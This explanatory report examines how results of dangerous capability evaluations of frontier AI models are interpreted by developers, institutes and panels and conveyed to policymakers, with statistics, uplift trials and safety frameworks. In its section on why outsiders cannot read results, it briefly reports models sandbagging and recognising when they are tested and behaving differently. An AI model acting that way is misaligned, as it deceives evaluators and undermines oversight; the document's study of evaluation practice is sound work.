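# Who translates the results of dangerous capability evaluations for policymakers and the public

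## Dangerous capability evaluations and the people between the test and the decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run these tests on their own models. Government institutes and independent groups also run them. Testing before a model's public release is called pre-deployment testing. The results influence whether a company releases a model, what safeguards it adds and how governments prepare. Ministers and citizens usually see someone else's account of the results rather than the results themselves.

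Dangerous capability evaluations are only a few years old. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, describes how Shevlane and colleagues set out a way to evaluate models for extreme risks, and how Phuong and colleagues turned the idea into tests of hacking, self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself) and a model's reasoning about itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a longer list, which includes psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All of these are capabilities, meaning things a model can do if somebody tries to make it do them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that the London defence institute RUSI published with Google's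 support, treats a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and the strength of its safeguards as separate objects of testing.

### The main forms of test

The cheapest form of evaluation is a set of questions. Testers put hundreds of them to a model, and a second model marks the answers against a rubric written by specialists. WMDP is a public set that covers hazardous knowledge. In an early exercise, the UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, used 101 microbiology questions. It reported that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% across models from 2021 to 2023 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Answering questions is different from working in a laboratory, however. AISI also warned in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

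In an agent task, the model takes actions instead of just answering questions. Testers give it a goal inside a simulated computer network, or "cyber range", and software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and use tools. Often the goal is to find a hidden string of text, the "flag", so that scoring can be automatic. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a recent test on AISI's hardest range, where the testers did not deliberately plant a way in. The two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed at every attempt.

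Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it, and measuring it requires human participants. The AI Security Institute likens its uplift studies to randomised controlled trials. Participants such as novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a task with AI help, and researchers compare their performance with that of people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These trials come closest to measuring what policymakers worry about, but they are slow. And because volunteers can't be allowed to make an actual weapon, researchers have to use a harmless substitute task, and somebody must then argue that it is relevant to the real one.

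In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. Some follow the steps of a fixed scenario, while others start with a broad goal and see how far the model will help them towards it. AISI usually tests each scenario only once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, and that results depend on the team's make-up, its instructions and the tools the model can use.

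Testers combine these forms, starting with the quick ones and moving to the expensive ones if something looks worrying. The AI Security Institute (AISI), in its early description of this approach, allowed one to two weeks for automated tests, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for full red-teaming and uplift studies. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that AISI and the independent group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's own timings, that is enough for little more than the lightest tests.

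### From a score to a public statement

Suppose that a model completes seven of ten attacks on a simulated company network. The table follows that invented result to the evening news.

| Step | In the invented case | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Seven attacks out of ten succeed | The testing team, at a developer, an institute or an independent group |
| Capability claim | The model can break into weakly defended networks without human help | The same team, in its test report |
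| Threshold judgement | The model has reached the level for which the developer promised stronger safeguards | The developer, under its own safety framework |
| Risk claim | Release would let unskilled criminals do more damage to small firms | The developer, a government institute or a security agency |
| Decision | The company releases the model with a block on hacking requests; a minister orders advice for small firms | Company leaders, ministers, regulators |
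| Public statement | A company report, a press release, an interview | Company and government spokespeople, then journalists |

Whether a score supports a claim about a model's capability depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. If a model fails three times in ten, it may have reached its limits, or the testers may have rushed. But testers who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will overstate what the model can do, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

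A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards are needed. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks from dangerous capabilities in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Under one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible causal path from that capability to severe harm. AISI says it aims to set in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. Otherwise, someone has to decide after seeing the score. Bengio and colleagues also found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

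The next step depends on safety engineering's distinction between hazard and risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Seven successes out of ten indicate a hazard. The risk depends on who wants to attack small firms, what tools they already have, how well the firms defend themselves, and whether the model's safeguards hold, none of which the test measures. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and noted that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. A reader who took "solved in every completed run" as the likelihood of a successful attack by a member of the public would be confusing hazard with risk.

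Testers use risk modelling to map particular routes from a capability to real-world harm. The AI Security Institute holds that test results cannot be turned into risk assessments without this modelling, and that detailed models often need highly sensitive information about threat actors. A tester may therefore be able to publish a score but not the reasoning that explains why it matters.

Decisions rest on findings that are often weaker than they sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" describes the evidence as much as the model. A company or government may reasonably act on that finding, but it differs from "the model helps novices", and a hurried reader can easily confuse the two.

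The public statement comes last. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release on AISI's findings, included the estimate that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Below that, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, commented on the government rather than the models tested: "This report shows how seriously the UK takes the responsible development of AI."

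### The intermediaries and their audiences

An intermediary here is a person or body that turns test results into an account that someone else acts on. Every intermediary has some interpretive discretion, meaning room to draw different conclusions from the same results without misstating them. Suppose the invented model was tested in a simulation with no human defenders. One writer could report that seven of its ten attacks on a company network succeeded. Another could report that they succeeded only in a simulation without defenders. Both accounts would be accurate, but a minister might respond quite differently to each.

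Developers, the first of the five kinds, know how they trained the model and test it with deeper access than outsiders normally get. Their main public account is the system card, a report they publish with a model to describe their tests and conclusions.

Government institutes test companies' AI models. AISI, part of Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), tests leading systems before release and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT described the British institute as a possible "trusted intermediary" between companies, government and the public, though without regulatory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot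 legally compel a company to share a model.

Security agencies bring knowledge of real attackers, much of it secret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised AISI on its harder cyber ranges. An agency can also brief ministers on conclusions it will not publish.

Independent evaluators work outside both AI developers and governments. METR measures how well models carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, Apollo Research looks for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend), and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. They need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

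Standing expert panels mostly collect and interpret other people's findings instead of running their own tests. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations. The United Nations has a separate scientific panel on AI.

Policymakers, journalists and the public need different things from evaluation results. A minister may need to know what to do this week. On 29 November 2026 AISI addressed a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published it the next day, which made advice written for him available to everyone. Bengio and colleagues observe that major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month. A legislator therefore has less use for one model's score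 than for a finding that will outlast the model. Regulators want to know whether a company has met its duties. In the European Union, as Hurel and colleagues describe, those duties include dangerous capability evaluations for general-purpose models that the law classes as posing systemic risk. Journalists need something they can explain in a few hundred words, and most citizens will learn of the findings through the press.

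### Why outsiders cannot simply read the results

The most basic obstacle to checking a result is that the model may not be available. Outsiders cannot rerun a test before the model is released, and building a comparable one would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Even invited testers face restrictions. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators can often send a model prompts and read its replies but cannot examine its internal workings. They also receive limited information about the model, much of which they cannot verify.

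The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and that it aimed to publish only selected results, holding back proprietary, sensitive and national security material. Some of this secrecy is justified. Test questions that leak into a model's training data inflate its later scores, and a thorough test of weapons knowledge could teach a would-be attacker. But people who read a published percentage often cannot see which questions the model got right or judge whether the questions were hard.

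The results would still be hard to interpret if everything were published. A model can score too high on a multiple-choice test by finding a shortcut to the answers. Experiments have also shown models performing below their ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A lay reader cannot tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low, and specialists may disagree. Hurel and colleagues say that policymakers and the public have limited knowledge of how frontier models are evaluated.

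Even a technically able official would not have time to keep up with the research. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, is itself a summary of other people's research, and it runs to more than 150 pages before the references. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. By 1 December, two other models had solved the much harder Zero Energy test.

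## Where judgement enters between a test score and a warning

Turning a test score into a warning would take judgement even for an official with unlimited time, full access to the model and a doctorate in biology. She would have to decide whether the test task resembles the real danger, whether the testers tried hard enough, what to compare the result with, how to combine several scores, where to draw the line, and whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. Interpretive discretion arises because honest readers can disagree on every one of these questions, even when the result is simply a series of failures.

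### Ten failures

Suppose that testers ask a model to carry out a harmful task ten times, and it fails every time. Its observed success rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. If the model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten straight failures is (1 − *p*)^10. By the usual convention, a statistician rules out any value of *p* that would produce so poor a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. So the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%, and ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds roughly once in four tries. (Statisticians who split the 5% between the two ends of the range get 31%, so a small choice has entered already.)

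A true rate of 5% lies well inside that range. Testers of a model with that rate would most likely see ten failures in ten attempts, which has a probability of 0.95^10, or 60%. But an attacker can make more attempts, and the probability of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

The testers could therefore write either of these summaries:

> The model failed all ten attempts. We found no evidence that it can carry out this task.

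> We cannot rule out that the model succeeds in up to a quarter of attempts. A persistent attacker might well get what he wants from it.

Both are accurate, though a minister might do nothing after reading the first and ask the company to delay the release after reading the second.

Facts outside the test help decide which summary is more useful. Fifty attempts are a realistic number if trying again is easy and the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, as when a program either opens a locked server or doesn't. They are much less realistic if each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work. The 92% also assumes that the attempts are independent, so it is far too high if the model lacks some necessary piece of knowledge and fails every attempt for the same reason.

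More testing narrows the gap. After three straight failures the upper bound is 63%. It takes 59 to bring it down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. A smaller test makes both summaries easier to write, because a tester who has barely looked can truthfully report both that he has "no evidence" of a danger and that he "cannot rule out" the danger.

A company may reasonably act on a finding of "cannot rule out", as several developers did in 2025. But no finite test rules out everything, so the phrase is of little use to readers unless they also know how large an effect the test would have detected. "We cannot rule out a success rate of 26%" describes a very different state of knowledge from "we cannot rule out a success rate of 1%", but both can be shortened to the same headline.

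### A trial with two accurate summaries

The same ambiguity appeared in the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, with safety training but no scientific guidance, on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence.

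The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A significance test gave P = 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If 6.6% of novices succeed without models, the top of that interval would mean about 17% succeed with them.

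"No significant uplift" and "some uplift not ruled out" are both correct summaries of those figures, and other results in the trial support the second. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

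These supporting results deserve less weight than the main one. The researchers turned to the pooled estimate after the planned comparison had produced too few successes to be informative, and anyone who analyses a trial in enough ways will find a result that looks significant. The main result is also weak evidence. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

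The trial does put an upper limit on the effect. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, took the result as grounds for "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if the reader knows what counts as large. Hong and colleagues describe the average uplift as "likely modest" but put its upper bound at about 2.6-fold. A biosecurity official might not consider it modest if 2.6 times as many people could make a virus.

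*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, provides unusually direct evidence of how informed people read these numbers. Before the results were known, the researchers surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the real figures and gave a new estimate of the chance that people would cause a catastrophic disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, thirty left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also fell within a notably narrower range once the forecasters had seen both the results and one another's predictions.

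### Which task stands for the danger

In the same month, a different team (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) published what looks like the opposite finding in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They also compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, using several of the same models, but their participants answered questions and wrote code on a computer instead of handling cells. On eight sets of biosecurity problems, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, lies entirely above the one from the laboratory study.

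Someone could cite the laboratory trial to reassure a minister, or the computer tasks to alarm her. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That reconciles the results, but which of them better represents the threat depends on what stops people from making biological weapons. The computer tasks are the better guide if the obstacle is knowing what to do, and the laboratory trial is better if the obstacle is "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people acquire by doing a thing and struggle to write down.

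Specialists disagree about that obstacle. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to use a pipette or keep equipment sterile in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial gives some reason to doubt this, since 71 of the 76 people without AI models did not complete the core tasks after eight weeks of unsupervised practice. But a motivated person might practise for longer or find a teacher.

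On the trial's DNA task, 60 people in the group with models had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 produced the right DNA, which suggested that poor lab technique was the main problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many people had requested the right DNA fragments along with others, then used the wrong ones at the bench. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong fragments and four more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate among people who chose correctly was 41%, about double the 21% that the original count implied.

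The mid-2025 models had often given the novices bad advice, and a reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Nobody can know whether the misadvised participants would have failed at the bench anyway. The reassuring finding may hold for years if the novices failed because they lacked manual skill, but it may already be out of date if they failed because the models gave wrong answers.

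### How much effort is enough

Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because testers can always try another prompt or give the model another tool. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, illustrates how much this can change a score. Its invented model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions and 63.7% with extra software, more computing time and credit for the best of five answers. In a separate example, an invented developer treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. If both examples described the same test, the amount of elicitation would determine whether the developer could rule out that skill.

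Choosing between an average and a maximum score also requires judgement. The average describes what a typical user would get, while the maximum shows the worst thing the model produced. McCaslin and colleagues note that the maximum may deserve extra weight where one dangerous answer could do serious damage.

When a test involves people, they have to elicit the model's abilities themselves, and they often do it badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using models, which suggests that the novices were not using them to their full ability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. More practice might have helped, although heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, points out that such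 trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. The users' clumsiness is relevant to what an ordinary novice could do today, but it makes the result too low as an estimate of what a determined group could do after months of practice.

### Compared with whom

Uplift is a comparison, so its size depends on what the testers compare the model with. Both February studies used internet search without AI as the baseline. The developer Reflection instead compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, an existing AI model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, on paper, with help from one of the two models. This is a reasonable comparison for a company to make before a release, because it shows whether the new model would add to what people can already get.

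Comparing each new model only with the last can also hide a trend. If each is only a little more helpful than the one before, every developer can report no material increase while the total danger grows. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect. Reflection's report cites a small sample and a significant outlier, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". That goes further than the comparison allows, because a small trial that cannot distinguish two models leaves open the possibility that both help.

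Human experts are another popular point of comparison, because "better than an expert" is easy to understand. Zhang and colleagues report that novices using models beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which they had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had between 15 and 30 minutes for each question. The significance of this result depends partly on how long the novices spent on the same questions and whether the experts had any reason to try hard. Bored or hurried experts score lower, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

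### Marking the answers

A person or program also has to decide what counts as a dangerous answer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much that decision matters. They took five widely used benchmarks, each with a set of harmful requests and a scorer, an AI model instructed to judge the replies. They collected replies from 13 open-source models and marked the replies to every set of requests with every scorer, giving 25 combinations for each model. Because every scorer marked the same replies, any difference between scorers' results came from the marking.

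In one case, the scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark labelled 97% of replies to that benchmark's requests unsafe, while the scorer from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, labelled about 12% of the same replies unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counted almost any answer as a failure, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer looked for specific harmful detail. Across the study, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because their sample was small.

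The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under every combination, but those in the middle moved more, and one model adapted for finance shifted by nine places. Agreement also varied with the type of harm, as the benchmarks ranked models in much the same order on fraud (an average correlation of 0.84) but in quite different orders on privacy (0.29).

These benchmarks measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it has a dangerous ability, and the study did not cover biological weapons. Its numbers therefore do not apply directly to dangerous capability evaluations. But the same problem arises wherever a second model marks free-form answers against a rubric, as in many tests of biological and chemical knowledge, because the score depends on the marker as well as the model being tested.

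### Combining scores and drawing the line

When a team must turn many scores into one finding, the result can depend on which criterion it uses. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. The team applied several criteria, and two of them gave very different results for the same model.

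| Type of weapon | Share of model-assisted work rated expert-level or better (threshold: 10%) | "Material uplift" over a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

A writer could report that the model gave expert-level instruction on all four types of weapon, or that it gave material uplift on only one. Gupta and colleagues treat uplift as the central criterion because, they argue, models can now all give expert-sounding instruction. That is sensible, because a model can explain something expertly and still add little to what a search engine provides. But the threshold for each criterion is a matter of judgement. The team chose 10% for expert-level instruction after discussion with specialists. At 20%, biological weapons would have fallen below the threshold, and at 30% nuclear weapons would have too.

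To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise a plan they already had. For at least one type of weapon, those two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, which doesn't count as uplift under a rule that requires both to rise. If a rise in either were enough, the same data could lead to a warning, while an average of the two might show almost no change. Gupta and colleagues fixed their criteria before collecting the data, which is the best protection against choosing a rule to suit the answer but doesn't show that they chose the right rule.

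### Which mistake is worse

Every threshold depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model would cause harm *C*, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause harm *L*. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*). This threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, and 1% if releasing the dangerous model would be 99 times as harmful. Two advisers who agree that there is a 5% chance the model is dangerous can therefore give opposite advice because they weigh the harms differently.

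Statistical conventions also weigh one kind of error against another, which few readers notice. By testing for significance at the 5% level, Hong and colleagues limited the risk of reporting an effect that did not exist to one in twenty. The risk of missing a real doubling of the odds was 64%. In most of science that is tolerable, because a false discovery misleads other researchers, while a missed one can wait for a bigger study. A security official might accept more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a real effect.

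Righetti argues in his METR post that the choice depends on whether a company can undo its decision. If a company keeps control of a model and a later trial reveals a danger, it can tighten the safeguards, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be acceptable. That reasoning fails for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. False alarms also do harm, for example by leading to safeguards that block answers to legitimate scientific questions. He adds that easy cases are disappearing. When models did worse than experts on biology tests, their low scores clearly indicated that they weren't dangerous. Now that models outscore experts on most of these tests, somebody has to judge whether they are.

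### What a report should disclose about its own judgements

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to let outsiders see and check such judgements. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and arrived at 28 requirements for a developer's report. Some would have settled questions raised above, since a report must describe how hard the testers tried, who the human experts were and how much time they had, and must give a margin of uncertainty for each score. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

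Five of the requirements concern interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues included them because they see "little consensus" about how to read test results or how much weight to give them in a decision. Under STREAM, a report must:

- state its conclusions about the model's capabilities and level of risk, and connect them to the evidence;
- say what results would have changed those conclusions, and whether the developer committed to that reading in advance;
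- predict how the model's performance might improve over the next few months as people find better ways to use it;
- say how long the responsible staff had to consider the results before release;
- describe any notable uncertainty or disagreement about what the results mean.

Committing in advance to an interpretation would limit discretion the most. Before the test that produced ten failures, a developer might have announced that it would call the model incapable only if the upper bound fell below 5%. It would then have needed 59 failures to make that claim, and could not have reported only "no evidence" after ten. Disclosing disagreement leaves the discretion in place but lets the reader see it. In the standard's invented example, three of eight safety staff dissent from the official risk rating, and the report gives their reasons. A similar report on the ten failures would give a minister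 both summaries.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could meet all 28 requirements with a poor test and a mistaken conclusion, although the report would give outsiders the information they needed to spot the mistake. The standard also applies mainly to question-and-answer tests and offers only preliminary guidance on trials with human participants. According to Gupta and colleagues, no developer's report had fully met STREAM's criteria.

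## The case for developers interpreting their own results

A developer chooses the tests, sees the scores before anyone else and usually publishes the first account of what they mean. It also has a financial interest in the model. Companies respond that nobody else knows the model as well or can act on the results as quickly, and that whoever is responsible for a release should have to work out what the evidence means.

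### What the companies argue

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argued in a 2025 report on third-party assessments that they "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal process, because internal teams have "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". Under a typical safety framework, a company's own staff test what a model can do and then, if it crosses a threshold, test whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Outsiders can check this work, try their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The developer decides when to involve them and how much to let them examine.

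Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains examples of how a developer's knowledge of its own models helps it interpret results. For several biology tests, the company used a "helpful-only" version with its safeguards removed, because refusals would have made the scores too low. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in an earlier model and could account for it, but an outsider might have mistaken a refusal for inability.

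In another example, Anthropic updated the software that runs a virology test that includes images. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic's staff knew what had changed and treated the differences as too small to matter. Someone comparing figures from two system cards could easily have mistaken them for a trend.

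A developer can also act on its interpretation immediately, without waiting for an outside body to agree. Anthropic was one of the developers that added safeguards in 2025 based on a finding of "cannot rule out", doing so when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that the company withheld the model from general release in April 2026 based on its own findings.

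The argument from responsibility is less obvious but may be the best of them. A company that releases a dangerous model has to answer for it. If an outside body had interpreted the results, the company could blame that body when something went wrong, and its staff would have less reason to examine the evidence closely. Outsourcing the job is also difficult in practice. The Forum notes that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that fully repeating a company's tests may require trade secrets.

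Still, companies don't always know their own systems well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons requests had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. The software flag that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody noticed. Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". An outside reviewer of the February report would have had little chance of finding the gap, but Anthropic missed it too, and now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

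Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate. The Forum gives outsiders a smaller role. Hardly anyone disputes that developers should interpret their own results first, but there is disagreement over whether anyone else should be able to overrule them.

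### How a company reaches a verdict

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it makes these decisions. It ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. Staff generally test several snapshots (versions saved during training), then judge the release candidate using its own scores and the trend leading up to it. Outside specialists contribute some of the evidence. For Mythos 5.1, experts in chemical and biological defence tried to plan attacks with the model's help, and the Frontier Design Group ran a planning exercise for biologists.

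The company then writes the system card. It also publishes a longer risk report, which covers all its models and isn't tied to a particular release. Outside evaluators who contribute a summary to the card don't necessarily control every word. METR (2026) explains that it had an unpaid agreement to test Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, and that it drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The company can also make mistakes when it summarises outside findings itself. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report.

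The rules on who must approve a verdict depend on the company's own reasoning. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that took effect in February 2026, identifies two special cases:

- If Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on "marginal risk", meaning how much its model adds to dangers that already exist, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that elects most of the board.
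- If a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted", an independent third party must review it.

The July 2026 version of the policy sets a very high bar for "highly capable", roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has reached that level. By August the Trust had gained the power to ask for an outside review of a risk report, but it did not ask for one for the August report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in the Trust's place he would at least ask for one next time.

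Outsiders rarely learn how close a decision was. An exception came in August, when Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that this was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The disagreement became public because Anthropic had given its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and staff messages, asked it to review the draft report, and published the review. The STREAM reporting standard would make it routine to disclose notable disagreement.

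A company's policy staff may have no formal part in judging the test results, but that judgment can determine what they do next. If Anthropic's scientists conclude from the tests that a model has crossed the company's higher biology threshold, the company is committed to identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon, drawing up policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and sharing these with policymakers.

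### The ruling on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 November 2026. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations can apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

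The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one, and Anthropic already treated earlier models as having reached it. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence now holds such projects back. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it would let this team design and use a weapon that, with only the AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This fixed baseline is sensible because it avoids the "ratcheting" problem.

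*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the system card. Each team used the model to work on a research scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements, and graders rated the teams' reports.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Estimated time to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
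| Participants who said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages); 14 of 16 (rare earths) |

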